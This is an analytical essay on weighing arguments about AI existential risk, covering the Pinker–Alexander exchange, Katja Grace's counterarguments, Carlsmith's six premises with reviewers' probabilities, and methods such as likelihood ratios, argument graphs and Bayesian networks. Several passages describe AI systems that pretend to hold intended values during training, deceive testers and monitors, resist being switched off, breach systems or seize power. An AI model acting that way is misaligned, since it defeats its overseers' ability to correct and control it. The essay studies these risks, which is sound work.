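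According to Robbins, Pinker also argues that AI's reliance on people to build chips and generate electricity is insurance against an apocalypse. This is an opposing argument, since it is meant to hold however intelligent the system becomes. Alexander believes people will hand over control of these supplies. *AI 2027* illustrates this view with an AI that covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it releases the weapons. AI's reliance on people therefore protects them only while it lasts, and Pinker and Alexander disagree about whether people would let it end.

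Pinker also objects to Alexander's estimate that the chance of AI wiping out humanity is between one in five and one in three, calling such figures "moods with decimal points". This is an undercutting objection. If it succeeds, Alexander has no good grounds for his figure, but the objection gives no reason to think that the danger is small.

A doubter can also accept everything Alexander says about intelligence and still deny that it brings much power. *Pinker on alignment and intelligence* describes an email discussion between Hanania and Pinker that grew out of Hanania's article on diminishing returns to intelligence. If each gain in intelligence adds less power than the one before, a system far more intelligent than humans might be only slightly better than they are at achieving its goals. An obvious reply is that a slight advantage could be enough if millions of copies worked together.

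| Point in dispute | Where it stood after the exchange |
|---|---|
| Larger models will keep failing at simple problems | Answered by later models |
| Progress will level off somewhere | Conceded by Alexander, but nobody has shown where |
| Intelligence is not a single quantity | Answered as far as a rough ranking goes, but still a good objection to expecting AI to be better at everything |
| Knowledge requires observation and experiment | Still standing, though it would probably slow a takeover without ruling one out |
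| AI relies on chips and electricity that people supply | Unresolved, because it depends on what people hand over |
| AI is dangerous and needs regulation | Common ground, according to Robbins |

The exchange is mainly relevant to Carlsmith's premise that power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity is powerless. His premise that people will be able to build APS systems mentions only *some* tasks that confer power, so it doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence.

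### Objections about goals

An AI system able to take power would also need a reason to do so. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, a podcast episode with Pinker, Shermer (2026) asks whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. Katja Grace, who co-wrote the list of ten arguments described earlier, had already examined this question in detail.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) divides the case for risk into three claims: that superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, that their goals will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe, and that systems with such goals will be able to take control of the future. She then lists gaps in the case, but leaves open whether anyone can fill them.

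One gap is that "goal-directed" can mean different things. A *utility maximiser* always does whatever best promotes a particular measure of success, so it usually has a reason to control anything that might help, including all the resources it can reach. But a system can push towards a goal without being a utility maximiser. Grace imagines a robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway, that reliably tidies a house but never looks for new ways to make houses tidy. Another AI system might plan and forecast for Walmart without considering whether to manipulate everybody's brains to increase the company's profits.

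This objection weakens the step from companies wanting goal-directed AI to AI seeking control of everything. Companies may even avoid maximisers, because customers dislike unpleasant surprises. If a slightly wrong measure of success leads a maximiser to do terrible things, it will also lead to smaller surprises of this kind. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

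The best reply starts from Grace's concession that there will be some demand for stronger kinds of goal-directedness, because goal-directed systems are valuable for working out their own strategies and weaker kinds do this less well. People also appeal to *coherence arguments*, according to which a system with contradictory preferences does badly by its own standards and so has a reason to make them consistent, becoming more like a maximiser. Grace answers that the attempt may fail. In her example, a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it decides to value oranges the same as pears, its preferences are still circular.

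Events since 2022 have weakened part of Grace's objection. She suggested that, if she was right, demand might be mostly for systems like the GPT and DALL-E of the time, which transformed an input without pursuing a goal. Companies now sell agents, and Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, discusses one from OpenAI that breached a Medicare portal. But what companies call an agent may still be far from a maximiser. Nobody knows how much goal-directedness it takes to cause a disaster, or whether commercial pressure will produce that much.

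Grace also denies that imperfect training must lead to terrible goals. People differ in their values, even after long reflection, so a range of values is acceptable. If an AI system's values fell within that range, a future it controlled might be no worse than one controlled by other people. Grace asks how far the values a system learns will be from those its trainers intended, and how far they can safely be. She thinks the actual gap could be very small. Image generators almost never leave the nose out of a face, though doing so would ruin the picture, and AI might learn values as accurately as it learns faces.

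She names the most serious reply herself. Training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to pursue its own, in which case *d* could be any size. The comparison with faces doesn't answer this reply, because anyone can see whether a generated face has a nose, but a deceptive system would behave as well in training as an honest one. A reader should probably worry less about ordinary training errors after this exchange, and ask separately how likely training is to produce a deceptive system.

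### Distraction, human frailty and checkpoints

Objections in newspapers and on social media are usually less rigorous than Grace's. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct three of them, which they call the distraction argument, the argument from human frailty and the checkpoints for intervention argument.

According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI is causing now because it raises investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and helps companies and politicians turn attention to the future. In September 2026, Korman similarly blamed the AI companies' fixation on a "machine god" for making ordinary security problems worse.

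Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and extra money could pay for work on both present and future harms. They add that many academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk alongside the executives. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half of them gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment.

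The distraction argument is about where attention should go, so someone estimating the probability of catastrophe can largely set it aside. Its conclusion could be true whether that probability was 1% or 50%. It gives no reason to reject a premise or an inference in the argument for risk, or to accept the opposite conclusion. At most, it affects how far to trust the speakers, as does the marketing theory about Hubinger's warning.

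According to an argument from human frailty, the danger comes from careless or malicious people and not from AI itself. This is a fair objection to a case that considers only rogue AI, but it mostly moves probability from rogue AI to human misuse of AI. It lowers the total risk only if AI makes such people little more dangerous than they already were. But Swoboda and colleagues describe how researchers easily repurposed a drug-discovery AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known.

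One objection is that people will have several chances to intervene before AI could threaten everyone. Developers can test a system before releasing it, governments can restrict it after the first accidents, and operators can switch it off. This is a strong objection to any scenario in which disaster strikes without warning, since all of these checkpoints would have to fail. The best reply is that they might all fail for the same reason. A system able to deceive its testers could probably deceive the people monitoring it later, and it might also resist being switched off. Companies or governments in a race might also ignore a warning they had understood. The checkpoints therefore lower the risk less if they are likely to fail together.

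### What divides optimists and pessimists

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) extracted chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, many of them with AI experts. Several language models worked together to find each conclusion, list its premises and show how the premises fitted together. They also labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal claim or a judgement about what is desirable. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

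The researchers collected 1,943 conclusions, typically with four to seven premises each. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker left at least one premise unstated. Speakers stated more than 90% of their factual claims and forecasts, but they left out about a third of their causal claims and about two-fifths of their definitions and value judgements. It therefore helps to identify an objection's unstated premises before looking for a reply. However, the models filled in missing premises on the assumption that each speaker was coherent, which may make some of the reasoning look tidier than it was.

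The AI scientist Yann LeCun argues that people can manage catastrophic risks as they arise. He says that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and that advances in AI will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Roman Yampolskiy likens permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says it would require the most complex software ever made to run without a bug for a hundred years or more, while the system kept modifying itself. Koçak and colleagues compare the two positions and find that the two men agree about the current state of the technology and consider extinction unacceptable. The two disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

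Both chains have gaps, which the researchers leave for others to find because they don't judge whether arguments are sound. LeCun's past examples of countermeasures are cases in which people survived the first failure, and Yampolskiy doubts that they would this time. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee safety for ever, but that is also true of a bridge. To show that catastrophe is very likely, he also needs the risk in each period to be large, or to continue for long enough to add up.

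Koçak and colleagues then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs and 26% for arguments about human relationships. The disagreements about existential risk came mainly from causal claims and forecasts. This is fairly good news for anyone trying to estimate the risk, since evidence can change a causal claim or a forecast more easily than it can change someone's values.

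Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's complaint that people worried about AI build chains of abstract reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". In the same podcast data, pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47, so an objection to long chains would apply almost as strongly to the optimists.

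### Rules for searching and stopping

As Gowers's change of mind suggests, a person's conclusion can depend on where she stops reading, even if every argument she reads is good.

Searching unevenly for replies has a similar effect. Suppose Tom and Mia find the same ten objections to a premise, and every objection has a good reply. Tom hopes the premise is false and looks up three of the replies. Mia is already convinced it is true and looks up all ten. Tom counts seven unanswered objections and Mia counts none, though neither has misjudged anything they read. Mia is better informed here, but if the replies had good answers, stopping at the replies would mislead her too.

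The remedy is to look equally hard for the best answer to every claim, whichever side it favours. If such a search finds strong arguments on one side and only weak ones on the other, that difference is some evidence about the premise.

A searcher should also state each view in words that the person who holds it would accept. Pinker's phrase "perfect omniscience" fails this test, since Alexander's argument requires only a system more intelligent than people. Alexander makes a similar mistake when he treats Pinker's 2023 remark about AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", as a denial that AI would become more intelligent. Someone can expect steady improvement and still doubt that it will be exponential.

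A view is harder to state fairly when its supporters haven't agreed on one version of it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for its critics to answer. A critic can choose one published version, such as Carlsmith's, and say which it is. The objection then counts against that version, and against others only as far as they share the disputed premise.

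Objections that repeat each other need merging before anyone counts them. Koçak and colleagues distinguish a *root* disagreement, which is independent of the others, from a *derivative* one, which would disappear if people resolved its root. For example, Grace argues both that an AI system's values may be close to ours and that human value isn't as fragile as people suppose. Both points depend heavily on how accurately training can instil values. Someone who treated them as fully separate would lower their estimate of the risk twice for much the same reason.

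The search can end when new layers no longer change her credence in any premise. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 that AI systems could overpower humanity. It falls to 0.3 after she reads Pinker's objection, rises to 0.45 after Alexander's reply, and then moves to 0.40, 0.41 and 0.41 as she reads on. (How far each argument *should* move her is a separate calculation.) If she had stopped at 0.3 or 0.45, her credence would have been too low or too high, respectively.

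A reader shouldn't stop just because one layer of objections or replies leaves her credence unchanged, since that layer may only repeat an earlier point. She should first read the strongest critic of the view she now holds. If she already expects that critic to shift her credence in a particular direction, she should shift it partway now, since she evidently believes the critic has a good argument. If she runs out of time while her credence is still changing widely, she should record its range as well as the latest figure, because that figure may depend mostly on which essay she read last.

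## Turning a chain of objections and replies into a probability

After following a chain of objections and replies, a reader still has to decide how much it should change her credence in the premise. She can estimate the premise's probability separately for the case where an objection is sound and the case where it isn't, multiply odds, or score the whole chain as a graph. Every method uses her own judgements as inputs, so none can correct for bad ones. The advantage of a calculation is that a critic can see which judgement to dispute.

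### Splitting the cases

Take Carlsmith's premise that safe planning systems are much harder to build than power-seeking ones, and Grace's objection that training might teach human values as accurately as it teaches faces. An objection is *sound* if it is true and really does count against the premise. This one is either sound or unsound, so

P(premise) = P(objection sound) × P(premise | objection sound) + P(objection unsound) × P(premise | objection unsound).

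Suppose Priya gives the premise a probability of 0.2 if the objection is sound and 0.6 if it is unsound. (All her numbers are illustrative.) She gives the objection a 0.5 probability of being sound. Her probability for the premise is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40.

She then reads the reply that a deceptive system would behave just as well in training as an honest one. This lowers her credence in the objection to 0.15 and raises her credence in the premise to 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.54. She next reads the rejoinder that researchers might detect deception by examining a system's internal workings instead of its behaviour. Her credence in the objection rises to 0.30, and her credence in the premise falls to 0.48.

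The figures of 0.15 and 0.30 come from applying the same formula to the objection and the reply to it. Suppose Priya thinks her credence in the objection should be 0 if the reply is sound and 0.5 if it is unsound. With a credence of 0.7 in the reply, she gets 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the objection. The rejoinder lowers her credence in the reply to 0.4, which gives 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. She can handle a chain of any length by starting with the latest argument and working back to the premise.

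Whatever Priya reads about this objection, her probability for the premise stays between 0.2 and 0.6. Even a perfect reply can't raise it above 0.6, because refuting an objection only removes a reason for doubt. People easily forget this, and a decisive reply leaves them more confident than they were before they heard the objection. That is reasonable only if the objection's failure is itself evidence for the premise, perhaps because able critics searched for years and found nothing better. In that case Priya should raise the 0.6 and explain why.

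The formula also shows when to stop examining an objection. Each change of 0.1 in Priya's credence in the objection changes her probability for the premise by 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.04. If she had given the premise 0.5 with a sound objection and 0.6 with an unsound one, the same change would move that probability by only 0.01, and she could spend her time better elsewhere.

The hardest input to estimate is usually the probability that the premise is true if the objection is sound. This need not be near zero, because a sound objection does not necessarily make the premise false. An objection that undercuts one reason for the premise may leave other reasons intact, and even an argument against the premise itself can be inconclusive. For example, even if training instils values very accurately, the premise could still be true if developers specified the wrong values.

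Splitting cases becomes unmanageable when there are many objections. Two objections produce four combinations of sound and unsound, and ten produce 1,024. Each combination needs its own probability.

### Multiplying odds by likelihood ratios

A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. It converts the odds someone had before seeing the evidence into the odds she should have afterwards:

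odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 3 on a claim, a probability of 25%, and finds two arguments for it with likelihood ratios of 2 and 3. If the arguments are independent, her odds become 1/3 × 2 × 3 = 2, a probability of 67%. If the weaker argument only restates the stronger one, it adds nothing, and her odds become 1/3 × 3 = 1, a probability of 50%. If the arguments partly overlap, the weaker one might have a ratio of 1.5 once she has counted the stronger one, and her probability would be 60%.

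Two pieces of evidence are independent in the sense required here if, for someone who already knew whether the claim was true, seeing one would not change the probability of seeing the other. Arguments about AI risk often fail this test because they draw on the same few ideas. The safe procedure is to take the arguments one at a time and ask how much more probable each is if the claim is true than if it is false, given everything counted so far.

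Overlap is also a problem for groups. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* that when several AI forecasters received identical evidence, their discussion turned into herding and they did little better than a single forecaster. Likewise, five commentators who have all read the same essay may provide little more evidence than the essay does.

It is less obvious what the evidence is when the item is an argument. A laboratory result might have come out differently, but an argument may contain no new facts, and then the reader has observed only that people looking for arguments found one this good. To assign a likelihood ratio, she has to ask whether they would have been less likely to find it if the claim were false. Clever people have been arguing about AI risk for decades and would probably have produced persuasive arguments on both sides whatever the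 truth was, so many purely theoretical arguments may deserve ratios close to 1. An event, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, is easier to assign a ratio to, because the reader can ask how often it would happen if containment were difficult and how often if it were easy.

Likelihood ratios have done well on ordinary forecasting questions. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du et al., 2026) introduces a procedure in which a language model first calculates a base probability, usually from a standard quantitative model. It then lists relevant factors that the base probability leaves out, merges or drops any that share a cause, gives each remaining factor a likelihood ratio, and multiplies the base odds by these ratios. The researchers tested the procedure on live questions that were settled in April and May 2026. They measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average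 squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The model GPT-5.4 scored 0.1225 (lower is better) with this procedure on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compared with 0.1342 when it searched and reasoned freely and 0.1494 for the market's own prices. In a smaller test on 37 events, removing the check for factors that share a cause worsened the score from 0.0764 to 0.0824, and having the model weigh the factors in prose instead of multiplying worsened it to 0.0815. With so few events, these differences could be luck, though they are in the direction expected if double counting does harm.

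There are two reasons for caution about using this procedure for AI risk. First, when the researchers reviewed a set of stock price forecasts, they judged that the model had the direction right for 73% of factors and the size about right for 66%, and that it overstated factors much more often than it understated them. A person who assigns ratios by feel may well overstate factors too. Second, most of the accuracy came from the base probability. On questions about whether a price or similar quantity would pass some threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.0980, and adding the factors improved this only to 0.0938 (lower is better). The starting point for a share price can be calculated from past prices, but there is no such record for an AI catastrophe, so the starting odds are as much a matter of judgement as the ratios.

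### Scoring a graph of arguments

Researchers in *computational argumentation*, a branch of AI, draw a debate as a graph, with arguments as points and arrows showing which argument attacks which. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung set out the basic theory in 1995. Researchers use it to work out which arguments a reasonable person could accept, based only on the attacks between them. In the most cautious version, the person accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks. The person then repeats these steps, disregarding attacks from rejected arguments, until nothing changes.

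An unanswered objection defeats the claim it attacks. If a reply defeats the claim's only objection, the claim stands again, which researchers call *reinstatement*. A rejoinder to the reply would reverse the result once more, so in a simple chain the last argument decides whether the claim stands, however weak that argument is.

Later researchers dealt with this by giving each argument a *base score* between 0 and 1 for how strong it is on its own. They also added arrows for support. Several rules exist for calculating an argument's final strength from its base score and the arguments connected to it. One of the best known is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", and Irwin, Rago and Toni (2022), in *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks*, give it in full. If an argument's attackers have strengths v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, their combined strength is

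a = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ),

or 0 if there are none. The supporters' combined strength, s, comes from the same formula. An argument with base score b then has a final strength of

b − b × (a − s) if a is at least as large as s, and

b + (1 − b) × (s − a) if s is larger.

Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.6 and an objection to it has a base score of 0.5. The claim's strength is then 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A reply with a base score of 0.7 reduces the objection to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.15, and the claim recovers to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.51. A rejoinder to that reply, with a base score of 0.5, lowers the claim again to about 0.41. Weak arguments have weak effects under this method, unlike in Dung's theory.

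These numbers are similar to Priya's because, on a chain of attacks, DF-QuAD gives the same answers as splitting cases would if every sound objection were fatal and the base scores were probabilities. Priya also got 0.15 for the objection after the reply, but she got 0.54 for the premise instead of 0.51 because she thought the premise might be true even if the objection was sound.

In general, though, a DF-QuAD score is not a probability. Probabilities of competing outcomes have to add up to 1, but the scores don't have to. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), for instance, every claim starts from a neutral base score of 0.5, so if four candidates are standing for one office, the claims that each will win start with scores adding up to 2. The rule also subtracts the strength of one side from that of the other, a step with no counterpart in the laws of probability.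 Finally, the rule gives no reason to expect that claims scoring 0.51 will turn out true 51% of the time.

This doesn't matter when the scores are used only to reach a verdict, as they usually are. *MArgE* (2025), which combines arguments from several language models, counts a claim as true if it scores at least 0.5. *Neurosymbolic Learning* sorts its scores into true, false and uncertain. Scores of 0.51 and 0.95 can therefore lead to the same verdict, but the difference between them matters a great deal in an estimate of existential risk.

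### Tests of argument graphs in forecasting

Irwin and colleagues kept scores separate from probabilities. They noted that earlier work had used probabilities to express doubt about whether an argument was valid or which arguments belonged in the graph, but did not let people argue about the probabilities themselves. In their system, someone proposes a forecast, such as a 75% chance that the Tokyo Olympics will not go ahead in 2020. Others give reasons to raise or lower the figure, then add arguments for and against those reasons. Each forecaster votes on the arguments for and against, and DF-QuAD turns her votes into a confidence score between −1 and 1.

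The confidence score limits how far a forecaster may depart from the proposal. With a score of −0.5, her forecast must be below the proposed 75%, but by no more than half, so it can't be lower than 37.5%. The system blocks any forecast outside this range as irrational, and she has to change her forecast or her votes, or add an argument that justifies her number.

Irwin and colleagues tested the idea by reconstructing four past debates from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, with 698 forecasts by 242 users. The group forecast became more accurate in three debates and less accurate in one, and the overall Brier score improved from 0.217 to 0.204. The system classed 82% of the forecasts as irrational, but that figure is hard to trust because the users had never voted on any arguments. Software inferred their votes from their comments and recorded a neutral vote on any argument a user hadn't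 mentioned. Many users may have had good reasons they didn't write down.

Researchers have since had language models write the arguments. In *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) had six models build DF-QuAD graphs for questions from two forecasting sites and counted how often the verdict was right. Giving the models news articles often improved accuracy, raising Gemma-2's from 68% to 81% on the Metaculus questions. Combining graphs from different models helped most when their arguments differed, which fits the finding about herding.

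Adding a second layer of arguments, which support or attack those in the first, often made the forecasts worse. On the Good Judgment Open questions, with claims starting from a neutral 0.5 and no news articles, one model's accuracy fell from 78% to 63% and another's from 67% to 56%. Gorur and colleagues suspect that the models filled the second layer with irrelevant points. When the models estimated the claim's base score themselves, the extra layer made little difference on these questions. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, far weaker than today's, so the result does not justify ignoring replies. It does suggest including a reply only if it is relevant, since the rule lets even an irrelevant one change the score.

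### Probability networks from written arguments

A *Bayesian network* is also a graph, but its numbers are probabilities. Each point is a claim that may be true or false, and an arrow from one claim to another means that the probability of the second depends directly on the first. Each claim has a table that gives its probability for every combination of true and false among the claims that point to it. This amounts to splitting into cases for many claims at once, with a computer doing the arithmetic.

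Meyer's 2025 project aims to turn written arguments about AI risk into such networks. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter about the project, introduces them with a standard example about a lawn. The chance of rain is 0.20. The grass is wet with probability 0.99 after both rain and the sprinkler, 0.80 after rain alone, 0.90 after the sprinkler alone, and 0.01 after neither. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the sprinkler runs on half of all days, whatever the weather. Someone who sees wet grass should then raise her probability of rain from 0.20 to 0.33. If she then learns that the sprinkler was on, she should lower it to 0.22, because the sprinkler would account for the wet grass without rain.

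Wet grass has a likelihood ratio for rain of about 2 for someone who knows nothing about the sprinkler, but only 1.1 for someone who knows it was on. A Bayesian network accounts for such changes automatically, which is useful when one uncertainty affects several arguments. For instance, two of Grace's objections depend on the accuracy of training. The network would represent that accuracy as a single node with arrows to both objections, so a discovery about it would change the weight of both.

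Carlsmith spent months setting out his argument with explicit probabilities, whereas most writers on AI risk leave the structure of their reasoning implicit. Meyer's project, AMTAIR, aims to automate the slow part of this work by extracting the claims, the connections between them and the probabilities from ordinary prose. Researchers could then compare different writers' views and see how a policy would change each result.

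The extracted network may misrepresent the text. The chapter's summary of Carlsmith, taken from an earlier modelling project, shows how easily this happens. The summary's first premise is that transformative AI arrives "this century", but Carlsmith's premises are about what will be true by 2070. The summary also puts the overall risk at about 5%, although the six probabilities it lists multiply to 6.4%. Readers should check any extracted network against the original text before trusting its output, particularly where the author gave no numbers and the software or its user had to supply them.

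### Implausible results from plausible rules

Safety engineers have tried to calculate confidence from arguments. Before a railway signalling system or an oil platform goes into service, its operator may have to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments. Most of the proposals included an example in which the method gave a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway made small changes to the examples and got implausible answers from nine of the twelve methods. They couldn't test the other three this way, because two had no worked example that they could reproduce and the third had one that didn't suit the test.

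One fault was that strong evidence on some points hid a serious problem on another. In an example with twenty-one hazards, Graydon and Holloway replaced good evidence about one hazard with almost entirely unfavourable evidence, and support for the claim that the system was safe fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. Another fault was that the answer depended on how the analyst divided up the hazards. When they relabelled nineteen of the hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence, support fell from 0.765 to 0.079. A different method barely responded to the most important input, the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When that confidence dropped from 85% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89% to 86%.

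DF-QuAD wasn't among the twelve methods, but it has similar faults. In the earlier example, an objection scoring 0.5 lowered a claim's base score from 0.6 to 0.30. If a critic rewords that objection twice and enters all three versions, their combined strength is 0.875 and the claim falls to 0.075. Strong support can also cancel out a nearly decisive objection. With one attacker of strength 0.9 and three supporters of strength 0.6 each, the same claim scores 0.61, slightly above its base score. Likelihood ratios are just as vulnerable to rewording, since entering the same argument twice, with a ratio of 3 each time, multiplies the odds by 9 instead of 3.

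Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply to Graydon and Holloway in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. They think most of the implausible results arise because people apply the calculations to unsound arguments. In their own method, assessors calculate confidence only after they have resolved every objection, or shown that any remaining doubt is negligible, and then checked that the conclusion follows. An argument with a hopeless list of hazards would never reach the calculation. On the objection about dividing things up differently, they reply that anyone who splits one test campaign into ten should have less confidence in each part, so the total should not change much.

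They also recalculate the hazard-list example by multiplying. With 90% confidence that engineers have dealt with the listed hazards and 85% that the list is complete, they get 76.5%. With 99.9% for completeness, they get 89.9%. Multiplying is far more sensible, but it counts only the case in which the list is complete, and a system with an incomplete list might still be safe. If the chance of that were 50%, including this case would add 0.15 × 0.5 to the first figure, raising it to 84%.

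Bloomfield and Rushby's defence works better for engineering than for AI risk. An engineer who finds an unresolved objection can redesign the system or run more tests until it is resolved. Someone estimating existential risk usually has to give a number while the main objections are still open, which is why she needs a probability at all. She can still follow part of their advice by discarding objections that replies have clearly refuted and checking that the premises lead to the conclusion before she calculates anything.

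Graydon and Holloway object that nobody had shown that these ways of applying probability theory give trustworthy results in practice. They don't claim that the theory itself is wrong. Part of the problem is the inputs. In one experiment they describe, thirty-one master's students judged steps in arguments on a five-point scale and later judged some of the steps again. Their two answers typically differed by between 0.6 and 1 point, though the arguments hadn't changed.

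### Choosing a method

For the one or two objections that matter most to a premise, splitting the cases is usually best, because it forces a person to say what she would believe if the objection were sound. The other methods let her avoid this. Likelihood ratios are better suited to separate observations, such as test results and incident reports, and make it easy to update an estimate when something new happens. If one uncertainty affects several premises or objections, a Bayesian network is worth the effort. A graph of attacks and supports helps keep track of a long debate by showing which objections nobody has answered and which arguments address the same point, but the final probability should not come from the graph.

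Graydon and Holloway's examples also suggest some quick tests for any calculation. An analyst can merge two similar arguments into one, or split one into two, and see whether the answer changes. They can also set an essential input close to zero and check that the answer changes. A week later, they can estimate the inputs again without looking at the old estimates.

Priya ended with 0.48 for her premise. Suppose she tries again and puts the chance that the objection is sound at 0.4 instead of 0.3, and the probability of the premise if the objection is sound at 0.1 instead of 0.2. Her answer becomes 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40. The second decimal place in 0.48 therefore meant very little, and she would do better to use a range of about 0.4 to 0.5 when she multiplies the probabilities of the premises together.

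## Multiplying the probabilities of the premises

Priya's range of 0.4 to 0.5 is for one premise, and Carlsmith's argument needs all six to be true. It is hard to choose the right six probabilities to multiply, and to know what the product means when most of them are little better than guesses.

### The chain rule

Rearranging the definition of conditional probability gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Adding a third claim in the same way gives

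P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

and the pattern continues for any number of claims. This is the *chain rule*. It is exact, and it works whether or not the claims are independent, because each factor already allows for the earlier claims. But the person using it must judge each premise as if she had just learned that all the earlier ones were true.

In 2021, Carlsmith gave his six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, 650 would have feasible APS systems, the strategically aware planners in his argument, by 2070. In 520 of those, there would be strong incentives to build such systems, and in 208 of the 520, safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look worth deploying. Power-seeking would then cause a trillion dollars of damage in 135 futures, disempower nearly everyone in 54 and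 amount to an existential catastrophe in 51, so the product is about 5%.

Nuclear engineers do the same calculation with an *event tree*, which branches wherever a safety system might work or fail and ends in outcomes such as core damage or safe shutdown. They can often base their probabilities on past failures, such as how many pumps of a given type have failed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that there are few methods for assigning probabilities to AI catastrophe scenarios.

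In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. His note announcing the change gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he changed. He need not have changed any of them much, since multiplying each of the first five by 1.15 would double the product.

Because the product is only a lower bound, Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his premises exactly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the total probability as the sum of two terms, one for existential outcomes that involve a specified catastrophe and one for those that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of power. The product of the premises' probabilities counts only toward the first term.

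### Which premises people disagree about

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Carlsmith, collected twelve reviews of his report, most of which included a probability for each premise. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, who answered alone, discussed their answers as a team and gave final figures in May 2023. The table compares the medians of those final figures with Carlsmith's figures and those of three reviewers: the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both later worked on *AI 2027*. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true.

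| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 25% | 65% | 77% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 40% | 75% | 75% | 58% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 90% | 90% | 25% |
| Nearly everyone disempowered | 40% | 20% | 80% | 95% | 5% |
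| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 95% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.5% | 30% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Overall figure given | 5% | 0.5% | 30% | 65% | 1% |

Dividing one person's probability for each premise by another's shows which premises account for the gap between their estimates. These ratios multiply to give the ratio of the two people's products. Kokotajlo's product is about 8.5 times Carlsmith's. Most of that gap comes from the premise about disempowerment, which contributes a factor of 2.4, and the one about difficulty, which contributes a factor of 1.9. Kokotajlo doubted that there would be suitable warnings before a disaster, or that civilisation would respond adequately if there were.

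Aschenbrenner's product is a tenth of Carlsmith's, though they gave the same probabilities for the middle three premises. Aschenbrenner expected APS systems later and thought mistakes would be relatively easy to correct. He also suspected that an AI system in control might have values only subtly different from ours, or better ones. If permanent loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe by definition, this last disagreement disappears, and the products become 1% for Aschenbrenner and 5.4% for Carlsmith.

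The superforecasters gave the first three premises a joint probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%, but gave the last three only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Persuading them that safe systems are hard to build would therefore not narrow the gap, because they largely agreed already. They doubted that dangerous systems, once deployed, would do enormous damage and that people would then fail to stop them.

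Their 1% was also their answer to a narrow question. The same exercise asked for the chance that out-of-control AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas) would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070, and they gave 6%.

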